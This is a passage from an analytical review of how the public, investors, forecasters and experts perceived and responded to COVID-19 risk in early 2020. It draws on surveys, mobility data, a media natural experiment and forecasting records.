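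All of these figures are self-reported, and some respondents may have exaggerated their good habits. People who answer online questionnaires for a small payment may also differ from those who never join a survey panel.

### Optimism and pessimism about infection

Optimism bias, the tendency to think bad events are less likely to happen to oneself than to similar people, may explain part of the gap between perceived danger to the world and perceived danger to oneself. Bottemanne and colleagues argue that this bias slowed the response. They cite a February survey by Raude and colleagues in France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, in which a large majority put their chance of catching the virus at around 1 percent. Some epidemiologists were warning that 40 to 70 percent of the world's population could become infected within a year.

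Whether 1 percent was too low depends on the period people had in mind. One percent of the French population is about 670,000 people, far more than had the virus in February but far fewer than would have caught it in a year of unchecked spread. Without a stated period, the answer could be read as either overreaction or complacency.

Bottemanne and colleagues also cite the 2009 influenza pandemic, when epidemiologists put the risk of infection at 11 to 19 percent and most people thought they were unlikely to catch the virus. Those people were right, because an event with a 19 percent probability is unlikely.

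Comparisons between oneself and others are better evidence. Studies by Dolinski and colleagues and by Kuper-Smith and colleagues found that people in Europe and the United States rated their own chance of infection below someone else's, even near the height of the first wave. Harris and Hahn have warned that such results can arise without bias. Suppose that a fifth of the population, such as nurses and bus drivers, have a 40 percent chance of infection, and everyone else has a 2.5 percent chance. The average is 10 percent, so four people in five would be right to call their own risk below average. To show a bias, researchers have to find that people's average estimate for themselves is lower than their average estimate for others, and that the people in the sample are not unusually safe.

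Other researchers study how people revise their estimates of risk. In these experiments, people guess how likely a misfortune is to happen to them and then learn the true rate. They tend to revise their guess more when the news is good than when it is bad. Garrett and colleagues found that this difference shrinks when people face an immediate threat. Bottemanne and colleagues therefore expect that people's estimates became more accurate as the virus approached. The rise that Wise and colleagues observed is consistent with this. But people still rated their own risk below that of others when the threat was most immediate, so any correction was incomplete.

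People can also overestimate a rare danger and still do too little about it. Bottemanne and colleagues cite Barron and Yechiam's hypothesis that people overestimate the probability of a rare event when asked to judge it, but act as if they underestimate it when choosing what to do. If this held in the pandemic, survey respondents could have reported exaggerated fears while taking few precautions, and correcting those fears with accurate figures might have led them to take even fewer. Bottemanne and colleagues offer no pandemic data that test this hypothesis.

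Psychologists could find a bias to fit almost any behaviour after the event. In *Can We Do Better Next Time?*, Misuraca, Teuscher and colleagues (2022) use about a dozen biases to explain why Italians went on meeting friends and shaking hands. One is the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists usually use it to explain why people exaggerate vivid dangers such as plane crashes, but Misuraca and colleagues use it to explain why Italians played down the virus, arguing that they could easily remember the media raising false alarms. They present no new data on which memories people had in mind.

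### Reflection and 17 precautions

One survey, *Cognitive Predictors of Precautionary Behavior During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), directly tested the dual-process account's prediction about reflective people. On 28 April 2020, 298 adults in the United Kingdom reported which of 17 precautions they were taking, including washing their hands, keeping their distance and wearing a mask. They also tried to solve six puzzles with tempting wrong answers, similar to the bat-and-ball problem. The researchers left out that problem because it had become too well known.

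People who did better on the puzzles took fewer precautions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. When the researchers grouped the precautions, they found this link only for cleanliness (r = 0.20), not for social distancing. The link accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in cleanliness between people. Another measure of thinking style, a questionnaire on how willing people were to change their minds, did not predict precautions overall.

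People who were more worried about their own safety and that of people close to them took more precautions. People who better understood how COVID-19 differs from flu also took more, and were more likely to report taking all 17. Knowing the relevant facts therefore seems to have mattered more than being good at puzzles. A reflective person who believes the virus spreads mainly through the air might even decide that disinfecting surfaces is a waste of time.

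The survey came too late to test whether reflective people acted earlier. By 28 April, the United Kingdom had been in lockdown for five weeks, shops and workplaces had closed, and people no longer had to work out for themselves that the danger was serious. Respondents most often said they were taking every precaution on the list, so reflective people could not report taking many more than others. A proper test would have required giving people the same puzzles and questions in February.

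### Growth and fear in four countries

Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, compared people's understanding of exponential growth with their fear. Between mid-April and early May, they surveyed 991 people in Chile, 1,500 in China, 775 in Italy and 3,614 in the United States. They asked how long a flu would take to infect a city of a million if one person infected two others on the first day and each infected person then infected two more a day. Only 13 to 22 percent in each country chose three weeks, the answer the researchers counted as correct. Most people in Chile, China and the United States chose two months or longer.

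Three weeks is the correct answer if the number of infections doubles every day. But as the question is worded, each infected person infects two more every day, so the number triples and the whole city would be infected after 13 days, making "two weeks" correct. The error does not matter much for the comparison with behaviour, because people who chose two weeks were no more cautious in Chile, China or Italy than those who chose two months.

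In those three countries, participants gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would take each of four precautions without an order from the authorities. They also rated how far they agreed that they felt "horrified" because of COVID-19. The table gives the average probability for each precaution. The figure in brackets is how many points higher the probability was among people more horrified than the median in their country, after adjusting for age, education, health and other differences.

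| Country | Wearing a mask | Avoiding crowds | Keeping children home | Avoiding hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 92 (−0.5) | 90 (+1.3) | 92 (+0.9) | 86 (+0.6) |
| China | 91 (−0.1) | 85 (+2.3) | 69 (+6.8) | 71 (+7.7) |
| Italy | 71 (+11.0) | 79 (+6.0) | 56 (+9.4) | 67 (+8.3) |

Podkul and colleagues conclude that fear is a much stronger predictor than understanding. This holds for Italy and for three of the four precautions in China, but in Chile fear did not predict any of the precautions, probably because almost everyone there already intended to take them. Fear made the largest difference where the average intention was lowest, and it made no difference to masks in China, where the average was 91. For the same reason, the Chilean data were unlikely to show a benefit from understanding growth.

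Participants who chose three weeks were slightly less cautious in China, by 3 to 8 points, while in Italy this choice had no clear relation to caution. But Chinese participants who thought the disease would take a year or longer were also less cautious on most measures. By late April, China had almost no new cases, and someone who understood growth well might have concluded that a mask was no longer very useful. If so, understanding would be a poor guide to what the same person would have done in January.

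The American survey asked about policy instead of personal precautions, and both worry about the virus and understanding of growth predicted people's answers. Among otherwise similar people, those who were worried about catching the virus had about 3.7 times the odds of fearing that the country would lift restrictions too quickly. Those who chose three weeks had about twice the odds of having this fear as those who chose two months. The two effects seem to be separate, since Podkul and colleagues report that people who understood growth were generally no more worried than others.

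Based on these results, Podkul and colleagues recommend that health campaigns appeal to emotion instead of explaining growth, but the results are correlations, which cannot support that recommendation. For example, having a sick mother may make a person both more afraid and more careful, so a poster that frightens other people might not make them more careful. When Lammers and colleagues helped people with the arithmetic of growth, stated support for distancing rose, which suggests that explanation can also work.

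### Telling people to reason or to feel

In *Telling people to “rely on their reasoning” increases intentions to wear a face covering*, Capraro and Barcelo (2021) randomly told some participants to rely on their reasoning and others to rely on their emotions, then asked whether they intended to wear a mask. In the first study, with 399 people, those told to reason expressed stronger intentions. In a sample that size, split into two equal groups, a difference generally has to be at least a fifth of a standard deviation to be statistically significant.

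A second study with 591 people added a group that received neither instruction and found only a non-significant trend. A third, with 930 people, again found stronger intentions among those told to reason than among those told to follow their emotions. When Capraro and Barcelo combined the studies, people told to reason also had stronger intentions than those given no instruction. The effect is probably real but small, and the studies measured what people said they would do.

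This result is some evidence against the idea that analysis rarely moves people to act. It is compatible with the finding that frightened people take more precautions, because fear and reasoning can both favour wearing a mask. An instruction to rely on emotions does not make anyone afraid of the virus, and may instead remind people that masks are uncomfortable or make them feel embarrassed about looking odd. Participants told to reason may also have guessed that the researchers considered masks the reasonable choice.

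*Experimental evidence that changing beliefs about mask efficacy and social norms increase mask wearing* describes experiments in which 3,100 Americans and 2,659 Italians read about imaginary situations. Telling them that masks protect the wearer made no difference in either country. Telling them that masks protect others strengthened intentions to wear one in the United States but not in Italy. In both countries, people were more willing to wear a mask, and to encourage someone else to wear one properly, when more people in the situation were already doing so, but in February 2020 hardly anyone in either country was wearing one.

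## Records of what people actually did

People can exaggerate their precautions in a survey, but records of phone locations, shop visits and share prices do not depend on what people say. In the United States, share prices fell steeply in the last week of February 2020. People began to move around much less in the second week of March, before the first stay-at-home orders and, in most places, before the first local death.

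### When Americans stopped going out

Cronin and Evans (2020), in *Private Precaution and Public Restrictions*, used location records from about 40 million phones to date the change in behavior. They tracked the share of phones that stayed at home all day and visits to six types of business. For each possible date between 15 February and 15 April, they fitted separate curves to the days before and after, then chose the date at which splitting the series most improved the fit. The chosen dates for all seven national series fell between 8 and 14 March. In 45 states, the date for the share of phones at home all day fell between 10 and 12 March.

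Cronin and Evans also recorded how many Americans lived under each kind of order.

| Date | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 5 March | 20 percent of Americans live in a county with a reported case |
| 5–13 March | 46 states declare emergencies, which release funds but restrict hardly anyone |
| 8–14 March | All seven national series break |
| 15 March | School closures cover half the population; no state or county has a stay-at-home order |
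| 24 March | Stay-at-home orders cover half the population |
| 29 March | Stay-at-home orders cover 80 percent |

In counties with a stay-at-home order, the first death came on average three days after the order and about 19 days after the emergency declaration. People in a typical one of these counties had therefore cut back about two weeks before the first known death there.

Other records also show that movement began to fall before statewide stay-at-home orders. According to *Data-Driven Modeling Reveals the Impact of Stay-at-Home Orders on Human Mobility* (2020), the average distance people travelled was already more than 20 percent below its January level when California announced the first such order on 19 March. *Mandated and Voluntary Social Distancing during the COVID-19 Epidemic* (Gupta, Simon and Wing, 2020) found large falls in movement even in states that never issued such an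 order. *Statistical Laws of Human Mobility under Large-Scale Behavioural Shock* (2026) found that movement in California and Massachusetts began to fall before the statewide mandatory orders.

Some of this behaviour reflected decisions by employers and universities rather than individual choice. By 6 March, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies had told staff to work from home, and by 13 March about 300 universities had suspended in-person classes. An employee whose office had closed would stay at home whether or not they were afraid.

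Phone records also miss precautions that don't change where people go, such as washing hands, wearing a mask or stocking up on food. Some people were taking these precautions in February. On 29 February, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, asked Americans to stop buying masks because health workers needed them. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* reports that Baker and colleagues found household spending rose early in the pandemic, possibly because people were stockpiling, and then dropped sharply. Cronin and Evans' data fit this, since visits to supermarkets, pharmacies and other essential shops were rising before the emergency declarations and were among the last to fall. Extra food costs little if the household will eat it anyway, so under the cost-loss rule it is worth buying even when disaster is unlikely. But people may also stock up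 only because they expect other shoppers to buy everything.

### Shops on either side of a border

The effects of stay-at-home orders and fear are hard to separate because a worsening outbreak causes both. To separate them, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared businesses that were close together but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. The researchers used phone records of visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries, and collected the orders county by county because many counties acted before their states.

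From the start of March to the week of 12 April, visits fell by 60 percent. A simple comparison makes the orders look responsible for most of this, because a business had about half as many visits when its county was under an order as when it was not. Goolsbee and Syverson then estimated an equation of the form

ln(visits) = a + b + c × order + d × asinh(deaths),

where a is a constant for each business and b is a constant for each commuting zone in each week. A commuting zone is an area within which most people both live and work, so b absorbs whatever affected the whole area that week, including general alarm. The function asinh works much like a logarithm but can handle counties with no deaths. With b in the equation, c was −0.076, which means that an order reduced visits by about 7 percent. Goolsbee and Syverson conclude that the orders explain about 7 of the 60 percentage points, and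 attribute most of the rest to people's own choices.

The result was nearly the same where one side of the border never had an order (c = −0.068) and where both sides issued orders but at different times (−0.080). When governments lifted their orders, visits recovered by about 5 percent. Customers did not travel further once an order began, so few could have been crossing the border to shop.

Deaths were also clearly linked to fewer visits. The estimate for d was −0.030, so six deaths in a county were associated with about the same fall in visits as an order. Taken at face value, the rise in deaths over the whole period would account for a fall of about 30 percent, half of the total fall. This calculation is only rough, because it applies a difference between neighbouring counties to the whole country.

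Customers also avoided crowds. Within each industry and state, visits fell by more than 70 percent at the businesses that had been busiest in January and by about 45 percent at the quietest. The shift towards quiet businesses was larger in places where more people had died. The orders affected where people went more than how often they went out. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30 percent and raised visits to food shops by 27 percent.

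The border comparison probably understates the importance of the orders, because it can only detect effects that stop at the border. If the Illinois order frightened people in Davenport, or led a company to close its offices on both sides of the river, the result would look voluntary. So would the effect of any government action that applied across the whole area, such as closing schools in both states in the same week.

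### How much of the change was voluntary

Estimates of the voluntary share vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as policy. Emergency declarations are the clearest example. In *Tracking Public and Private Responses to the Covid-19 Epidemic*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that average time at home rose from 9.1 hours a day on 1 March to 13.9 on 14 April. They estimated that it would have reached only 11.3 without the declarations, and so associated 55 percent of the rise with policy. Cronin and Evans also found that declarations kept people at home, but they count that effect as private because a declaration forces almost no one to do anything.

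Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), writing for the International Monetary Fund, estimate that across 128 countries a full lockdown, including school closures, business closures and travel restrictions, reduced movement by about 25 percent within a week. They estimate that each doubling of daily cases reduced movement by about 2 percent, so cases would have to double more than twelve times to have the same effect. They note that they may underestimate voluntary distancing, because people also respond to things other than case counts, such as official announcements or news that a celebrity is infected.

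| Study | What counts as policy | Estimated contribution of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | Stay-at-home orders | About a tenth of the fall in visits |
| Cronin and Evans | All restrictions, but not emergency declarations | 17–26% of the fall in visits to restaurants, hotels and other non-essential businesses; about half for essential shops; nearly three-quarters of the rise in phones at home all day |
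| Gupta and colleagues | Emergency declarations | 55% of the rise in time at home |
| Caselli and colleagues | All lockdown measures | Roughly equal to voluntary distancing in emerging economies, smaller in rich countries, larger in poor ones |

Caselli and colleagues suggest that people in poor countries did less voluntary distancing because fewer of them could work from home or live on savings. A street vendor who kept working may have been just as afraid as an office worker who stayed home.

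Governments can also change behaviour without forcing anyone. Japan's state of emergency only asked people to stay in, yet *Japan’s voluntary lockdown* estimates that it reduced outings by 8.5 percent, slightly more than Goolsbee and Syverson found for compulsory American orders. In Europe, compulsion seems to have made more difference. *Early social distancing policies in Europe, changes in mobility* links compulsory stay-at-home orders in 27 countries to a 16.7 percent fall in movement and voluntary ones to an 8.4 percent fall, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. *Pandemic responsiveness* finds that people reacted to reported deaths even without an order, but more than twice as strongly when one was in force. If orders and reported deaths strengthen each other's effect in this way, the change in behaviour cannot be divided into a fixed share for each.

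Recent reanalyses have not settled how much of the change came from policy and how much from people's own behaviour. Yang, Gaulin and colleagues (2025), in *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, found that much of the fall in American movement came before state lockdowns. Reported cases, deaths and whether a lockdown was in force together accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in states' movement over time. Cases and deaths alone accounted for 46 percent, so both the reported toll and the lockdowns seem to have mattered. The model in *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) attributes most of the early fall in transmission in New York and England to formal measures, with behaviour mattering more later. But fear rose in the same weeks as the rules tightened, so the split between the two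 depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

These two studies also measure different things, because less movement does not reduce infection by a fixed amount. In *Inferring Mobility Reductions from COVID-19 Disease Spread along the Urban-Rural Gradient*, Paltra, Dehning and colleagues (2025) found that people in large German cities reduced their movement most in response to the disease, but that this only partly translated into lower infection peaks.

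The American evidence strongly indicates that stay-at-home orders came too late to have started the change in people's behavior. It is much weaker on how much people would have changed their behavior if governments had done nothing, because emergency declarations, school closures and official warnings had reached almost everyone by late March.

### Two programmes on one network

A natural experiment on American television showed that the message people heard about the virus could change how soon they acted. Fox News broadcast the country's two most popular cable news programmes, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, back to back. They had covered similar topics in similar ways in 2019. But Carlson began warning in late January 2020 that the virus was a serious threat, while Hannity mostly ignored it or played it down until early March. By mid-March, both treated it as serious.

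For *Opinions as Facts* (2022), Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues first surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or older who watched Fox News. Hannity's viewers said they had changed their behaviour four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier. In February, the most common changes were washing hands more and keeping a distance from others, including by avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers therefore changed their behaviour about a week later than Carlson's by their own accounts, and when infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week.

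The survey relies on memory, and cautious people may simply have preferred Carlson. The researchers therefore compared cases and deaths across counties. Counties where *Hannity*'s audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's had 2 percent more deaths by 21 March, 4 percent more by 28 March and 9 percent more by 11 April. The researchers compared only counties in the same state and adjusted for differences in age, income, health, politics and other characteristics.

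Places that prefer *Hannity* could still differ in ways that the researchers did not measure. To reduce this problem, they looked for viewers who saw *Hannity* because of when they watched television. For each area, they multiplied the share of households watching television when *Hannity* was on, leaving out those watching Fox, by Fox's popularity at other times of the evening. Suppose Fox attracts a tenth of viewers in two towns, but 60 percent of households in one town and 40 percent in the other are watching television when *Hannity* is on. About 6 percent of households in the first town and 4 percent in the second will see *Hannity*, even if both towns like him equally.

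Bursztyn and colleagues also controlled separately for viewing hours and for Fox's popularity, so only the combination of the two could produce the result. That combination did not correlate with the local Republican vote or with belief in human-caused climate change. With this method, they again found more cases and deaths where more people were likely to see *Hannity*. The timing also fits, because the effect on cases levelled off in mid-March, after the programmes had converged, and the effect on deaths levelled off about two weeks later. They found some effect on staying at home too, but doubt it was the main cause of the extra deaths. Milder precautions, which don't show up in phone records, may have mattered more.

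If a television presenter could bring precautions forward by several days, people's calm in February was not a fixed response to a distant danger. They needed someone they trusted to tell them it was serious. This supports the explanations based on poor information and following others, but it does not rule out fear as an explanation. Besides reporting numbers, Carlson blamed China for hiding the outbreak, which gave the danger the kind of human culprit that Gilbert thinks people are quick to fear. The study cannot separate the effect of what Carlson's viewers learned from the effect of how he made them feel.

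### Share prices

Investors had money at stake and could act in minutes. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at a record 3,386 on 19 February 2020. On 24 February, after Italy found a large outbreak and closed off several towns, it fell by 3 percent. By 28 February it was 13 percent below its record. It fell by 12 percent on 16 March and reached its lowest close, 2,237, on 23 March, 34 percent below the record.

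By 19 February 2020, Wuhan had been locked down for almost four weeks, and estimates that the virus was probably spreading exponentially in other Chinese cities had been public since the end of January. Yet the S&P 500 had risen 5 percent since 31 January, to a record high. If professional investors were buying shares at those prices, they seem to have under-reacted just as the public did, despite having every reason to study the evidence.

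However, a small chance of disaster should lower prices only a little. If investors think a pandemic has probability p and would reduce share prices by a fraction D, prices should fall by about p × D. A 10 percent chance of a 34 percent fall should therefore lower prices by about 3.4 percent, and the index did fall by 3 percent in the second half of January. It then recovered while China was reporting fewer new cases outside the province around Wuhan, which investors could reasonably have taken as a sign that containment was working. The Italian outbreak was strong evidence that containment had failed elsewhere. If investors raised p from 10 to 50 percent in response, that alone would justify a fall of about 14 percent.

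Neither side can prove its case from one episode, because the record price on 19 February could have reflected a sensible forecast that turned out to be wrong. A better test would be to check whether prices usually start too high across many outbreaks, including those that caused little harm. Share prices are also a poor measure of how many deaths investors expected, because they reflect companies' profits over many years, interest rates and government support. The index passed its February record on 18 August 2020, while the epidemic continued.

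The timing is more informative than the price level. Investors sold heavily before the United States reported its first death on 29 February, and about two weeks before Americans began staying at home. Selling shares is much easier than giving up work and time with friends, so investors may not have understood the danger better, but their selling shows that people could act on a distant outbreak when acting was easy.

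### Nearby deaths as a source of fear and of information

The dual-process account predicts calm through February and a strong response once the harm is visible nearby. Americans' movements fit the predicted timing but not the prediction about nearby harm, because they changed in most states at about the same time, before most counties had a death. That same week, WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic, professional basketball stopped and the United States restricted travel from Europe. These national events may have frightened people, but they could also have informed them or shown them that others were taking the virus seriously.

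Local deaths did matter afterwards. Cronin and Evans found that a county's first death usually reduced movement more than any single government measure did. This is what the account predicts, but someone who felt no fear at all could respond in the same way. Suppose a resident of a county of 100,000 people thinks there is a 10 percent chance that 1,000 of them are infected and a 90 percent chance that only 10 are. The expected number is 109. Suppose also that a death this week has a 50 percent chance if the outbreak is large and a 1 percent chance if it is small. If someone dies, the probability of a large outbreak becomes

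(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 85 percent,

and the expected number of infections rises to about 850. The resident's risk from an ordinary shopping trip is now nearly eight times as high as they had thought, so staying at home is a reasonable response to the news. With so few tests available in March 2020, a death was some of the best evidence people had about their own town.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart if people already knew how many of their neighbours were infected. A death would then add little to what people knew about their risk, so any further drop in movement would point to fear. Researchers could look for such a drop later in the pandemic, when testing was widespread, but the records from March 2020 cannot separate the two explanations.

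These records do give some evidence on another prediction, that frightened people take precautions with little regard for the level of risk. The shift from busy shops to quiet ones suggests that people distinguished between greater and smaller dangers. But *Systematic literature review on impacts of COVID-19 pandemic* reports that Ghader and colleagues found Americans stopped increasing their distancing after about two weeks, although cases kept rising. That could mean their fear no longer tracked the risk, though Ghader and colleagues suggest instead that everyone who could stay at home was already doing so.

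## What experts, forecasters and commentators concluded

In February 2020, many of the people who publicly analysed the epidemic, including several experts on how people misjudge risk, concluded that their readers had little to fear. Their conclusions conflict with the dual-process account's assumption that analysis reveals the danger.

### Warnings against fear

David Ropeik, a risk communication consultant, listed reasons for excessive fear of the coronavirus in *The cognitive biases that make coronavirus seem scarier than it is*, published in the Anchorage Daily News. He wrote that people easily remember earlier scares such as SARS, Ebola and Zika, fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and pay attention to whatever everyone else is watching. He called flu "a far more infectious and deadly disease".

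Ropeik also thought people were jumping to conclusions because the outbreak matched what experts had told them to expect: a virus that passes from animals to humans, probably in East Asia. But if the experts had good grounds for that warning, the match was a reason to be more concerned about this outbreak than about one that did not fit it.

The psychologist David DeSteno made a similar case in *How Fear Distorts Our Thinking About the Coronavirus*, published in The New York Times when the United States had 12 confirmed cases. He argued that news from China was making people "more worried than we need be" (quoted in Quartz) and that fear was feeding false rumours and suspicion of Asian people. He cited a study by Jennifer Lerner from the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, in which fear made people think another terrorist attack was more likely.

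Lerner's result shows that fear raises people's estimates of risk, but not whether the raised estimates are too high. Fear could make the estimate of someone who started out too calm more accurate. DeSteno's evidence that Americans had overestimated the risk was the count of 12 cases, which came from testing only recent travellers to China and their contacts.

### Sunstein's argument

Cass Sunstein, who coined the term "probability neglect", made the fullest argument in a Bloomberg Opinion column on 28 February. He wrote that people pay too little attention to how likely an outcome is when it stirs strong emotions, as in the electric-shock experiment, and that a new and sometimes fatal disease stirs such emotions. Most people in North America and Europe, he argued, did not "need to worry much" about catching it, even if they were travelling to Italy. Unless the disease was soon contained,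 he expected people to cancel holidays and avoid whole countries without adequate reason, and the economy to suffer as a result. He proposed telling people the probabilities. In a midsize city with a few diagnosed cases, for example, residents would calm down if they learned that their risk of catching the disease was much lower than their risk of flu or strep throat.

There was little evidence for the first step. UnHerd's *Don't trust the psychologists on coronavirus* (2020) pointed out that the experiment involved 156 undergraduates and an imaginary shock. Sunstein also gave no figures on how frightened people were. In the AP-NORC poll two weeks earlier, Americans had been about as worried about flu as about the coronavirus.

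A larger problem is that Sunstein judged precautions by the risk on the day he wrote. If 30 people in a city of 300,000 have the virus, a random resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being infected and little to worry about that day. But if infections double every three days, about 30,700 people, or one in ten, will have caught the virus a month later. Flu and strep throat do not become a thousand times more common in a month, so comparing the virus's risk with theirs can be accurate today and still mislead people about what to prepare for. Someone who cancels an April holiday is avoiding the risk in April, which may be much higher than today's. The world already had more than 83,000 confirmed cases when the column appeared, according to UnHerd, and the virus was spreading in several countries.

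Another early reply on UnHerd accused Sunstein of contradicting himself by first saying that no one could specify the size of the threat and then calling people's fears exaggerated. That is a little unfair, because a person can know that their own risk this week is low without knowing how bad the epidemic will become. The objection is stronger against his advice, since nobody could call the precautions excessive without some view of how bad the epidemic might become.

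Sunstein soon reached the opposite conclusion by similar methods. In his 26 March Bloomberg Opinion column, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*, he weighed the costs and benefits of social distancing. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, because people ask for about $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam had estimated that moderate distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths, worth $17 trillion at that value, or over $8 trillion after adjusting for the age of those saved. Sunstein concluded that the most hard-headed analysis justified extensive precautions.

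Those estimates were only a few days old, so he could not have used them in February, but a rough version of the same calculation was possible then. If an analyst had put the chance of such an epidemic at 10 percent, the expected value of $8 trillion in benefits would have been $800 billion, or about $6,000 per American household. Sunstein's first column left out that calculation because he analysed the wrong quantity, not because he lacked fear.

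### Academic replies

Sieroń (2020), in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?*, argued that Sunstein was wrong to apply probability neglect to the pandemic. He suggested that people who played down the threat and took no precautions may have had exponential growth bias. The experiments on growth make this plausible, but a population can have both biases, and a person can exaggerate today's risk while underestimating next month's.

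Sieroń's other objection is that probability theory is hard to apply to pandemics because they are uncertain and "non-ergodic". A process is non-ergodic when the average result across many people differs from what one person gets over time. A reply to Sunstein in Merion West illustrates this with two games of Russian roulette. Each round of either game carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and pays $1,000 for surviving, which matches the price of risk that regulators use. If a million people play one round each, about 100 die and the rest collect the prize. If one person commits to a million rounds, that person is practically certain to die.

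In March 2020, the statistician Harry Crane attacked what he called naive probabilism, the view that all rational thought comes down to calculating probabilities. He blamed it for leaders' failure to act on what was obvious.

These critics are right that a government can learn little from a small risk per person when everyone faces the same danger at once. But their examples do not refute the cost-loss rule, because anyone who counts the full loss, including the chance of ruin, will refuse the million rounds. Uncertainty about the probability is a harder problem, but a decision maker who rejects a single number can still check whether a precaution is worthwhile at probabilities of 1, 5 and 20 percent.

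### The superforecasters' 3 percent

Superforecasters are people who scored in roughly the top 2 percent of forecasting tournaments that the political scientist Philip Tetlock ran. On 20 February 2020, a group of them gave a 3 percent probability that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases one month later. According to the Winton Centre's *New blog: It's the ignorance, stupid*, they saw no reason to change that estimate two weeks later.

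The public could answer the same question on the forecasting website Good Judgment Open, where it was titled *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). It drew 831 forecasters and closed on 19 March, one day before the deadline, with the answer "More than 200,000".

One surprise cannot prove that a forecast of 3 percent was unreasonable, because events given that probability should happen about once in 33 times. The forecast still does badly on the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens. A perfect score is 0. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the 3 percent forecast scores 0.94, while a forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25.

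In February, forecasters had reasonable grounds to expect a low total, because China had most of the world's cases and was reporting fewer new ones. A low forecast was harder to defend in early March. By 3 March there were 10,566 cases outside China, and that count had been doubling every 4.7 days. Another 17 days at that rate would bring it to about 130,000. Adding the roughly 80,000 cases China had already reported gives a total of about 210,000. Yet Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that the superforecasters' confidence in a total between 100,000 and 200,000 peaked that month at 96 percent. They may have expected governments to slow the spread in time.

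On 13 March they still put the probability of a total above 200,000 at only 13 percent. Eurasia Group noted in its commentary that WHO had counted 125,288 cases the day before, about 7,000 more than the previous day, and that "at this rate" the total would be around 190,000 on 20 March. That is close to a straight-line projection. If the total had grown by the same percentage each day, it would have reached about 198,000, which implies nearly even odds of passing 200,000. Eurasia Group added that faster spread and wider testing could easily push the count above that threshold.

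The people who wrote the questions also seem to have expected a smaller epidemic. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) asked how many deaths WHO would report by 1 June. The latest figure at the time was 2,009. The top range, "More than 5,500", was correct by 15 March, eleven weeks before the June date.

### The experts' forecasts

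Infectious disease experts did no better with American case counts. On 16 and 17 March, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 18 of them how many cases the country would have reported by 29 March. According to Tom Chivers on UnHerd, their average answer was 20,000, and the actual count was 122,653. The country had already reached about 20,000 cases by 21 March, according to Axios' *Even the best coronavirus scenario is terrible* (2020).

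The United States had reported 1,514 cases by 12 March. To reach 20,000 by 29 March, the count would have had to double every 4.6 days. It actually doubled every 2.7 days, partly because testing expanded. The experts had to predict that expansion too, because the question was about reported cases.

Only three of the 18 experts gave a range that included the outcome. This suggests severe overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence than 18 independent forecasts would be, because all the experts were forecasting the same epidemic. One unexpected jump in testing could make nearly all of them wrong at once.

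The same experts did better at forecasting the eventual death toll. They expected about 200,000 American deaths in 2020, with a range from 19,000 to 1.2 million, and the final count was 379,705. They seem to have understood that the epidemic could be a catastrophe but misjudged how soon the numbers would rise. Tetlock similarly said in Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* that experts were "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but perhaps less good at adapting as the crisis developed. According to the Pulitzer Center, the experts' short-term forecasts improved as the pandemic went on.

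Some forecasters acknowledged how little they knew by giving wide ranges. On 25 March, when the United States announced its thousandth death, the superforecaster Tom Liptay predicted 12,000 deaths by 13 April, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 3,000 and 50,000. His best estimate was just over half the actual figure of 22,108, but a hospital that had planned for the upper part of his range would have been ready.

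### Experts and the public

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts by 140 British experts with those by 2,086 members of the public. Almost all answered between 7 and 12 April 2020. The researchers recruited the experts, most of them statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, through social media. The table gives median estimates for the end of 2020. "Numerate public" means members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a test of skill with numbers.

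| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Every group greatly underestimated the number of deaths. For each of four questions, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the outcome, so about three of each person's ranges should have contained it. The average was 1.8 for experts, 0.7 for the numerate public and 0.5 for the public as a whole.

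The median member of the public expected the virus to infect about a twenty-fifth as many people as it did, but to kill more than three times as large a share of those infected in Britain. People who dread a vivid outcome and misjudge growth would make both mistakes. So would people who relied on official figures, which showed too few infections and made the disease look deadlier than it was because British tests in April went mainly to the seriously ill.

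Knowing the subject helped more than being good with numbers. Numerate members of the public did better than other members of the public but much worse than the experts on everything except deaths, where the gap was smaller. Similarly, in the British survey, knowing how COVID-19 differs from flu predicted precautions better than skill at reasoning puzzles did.

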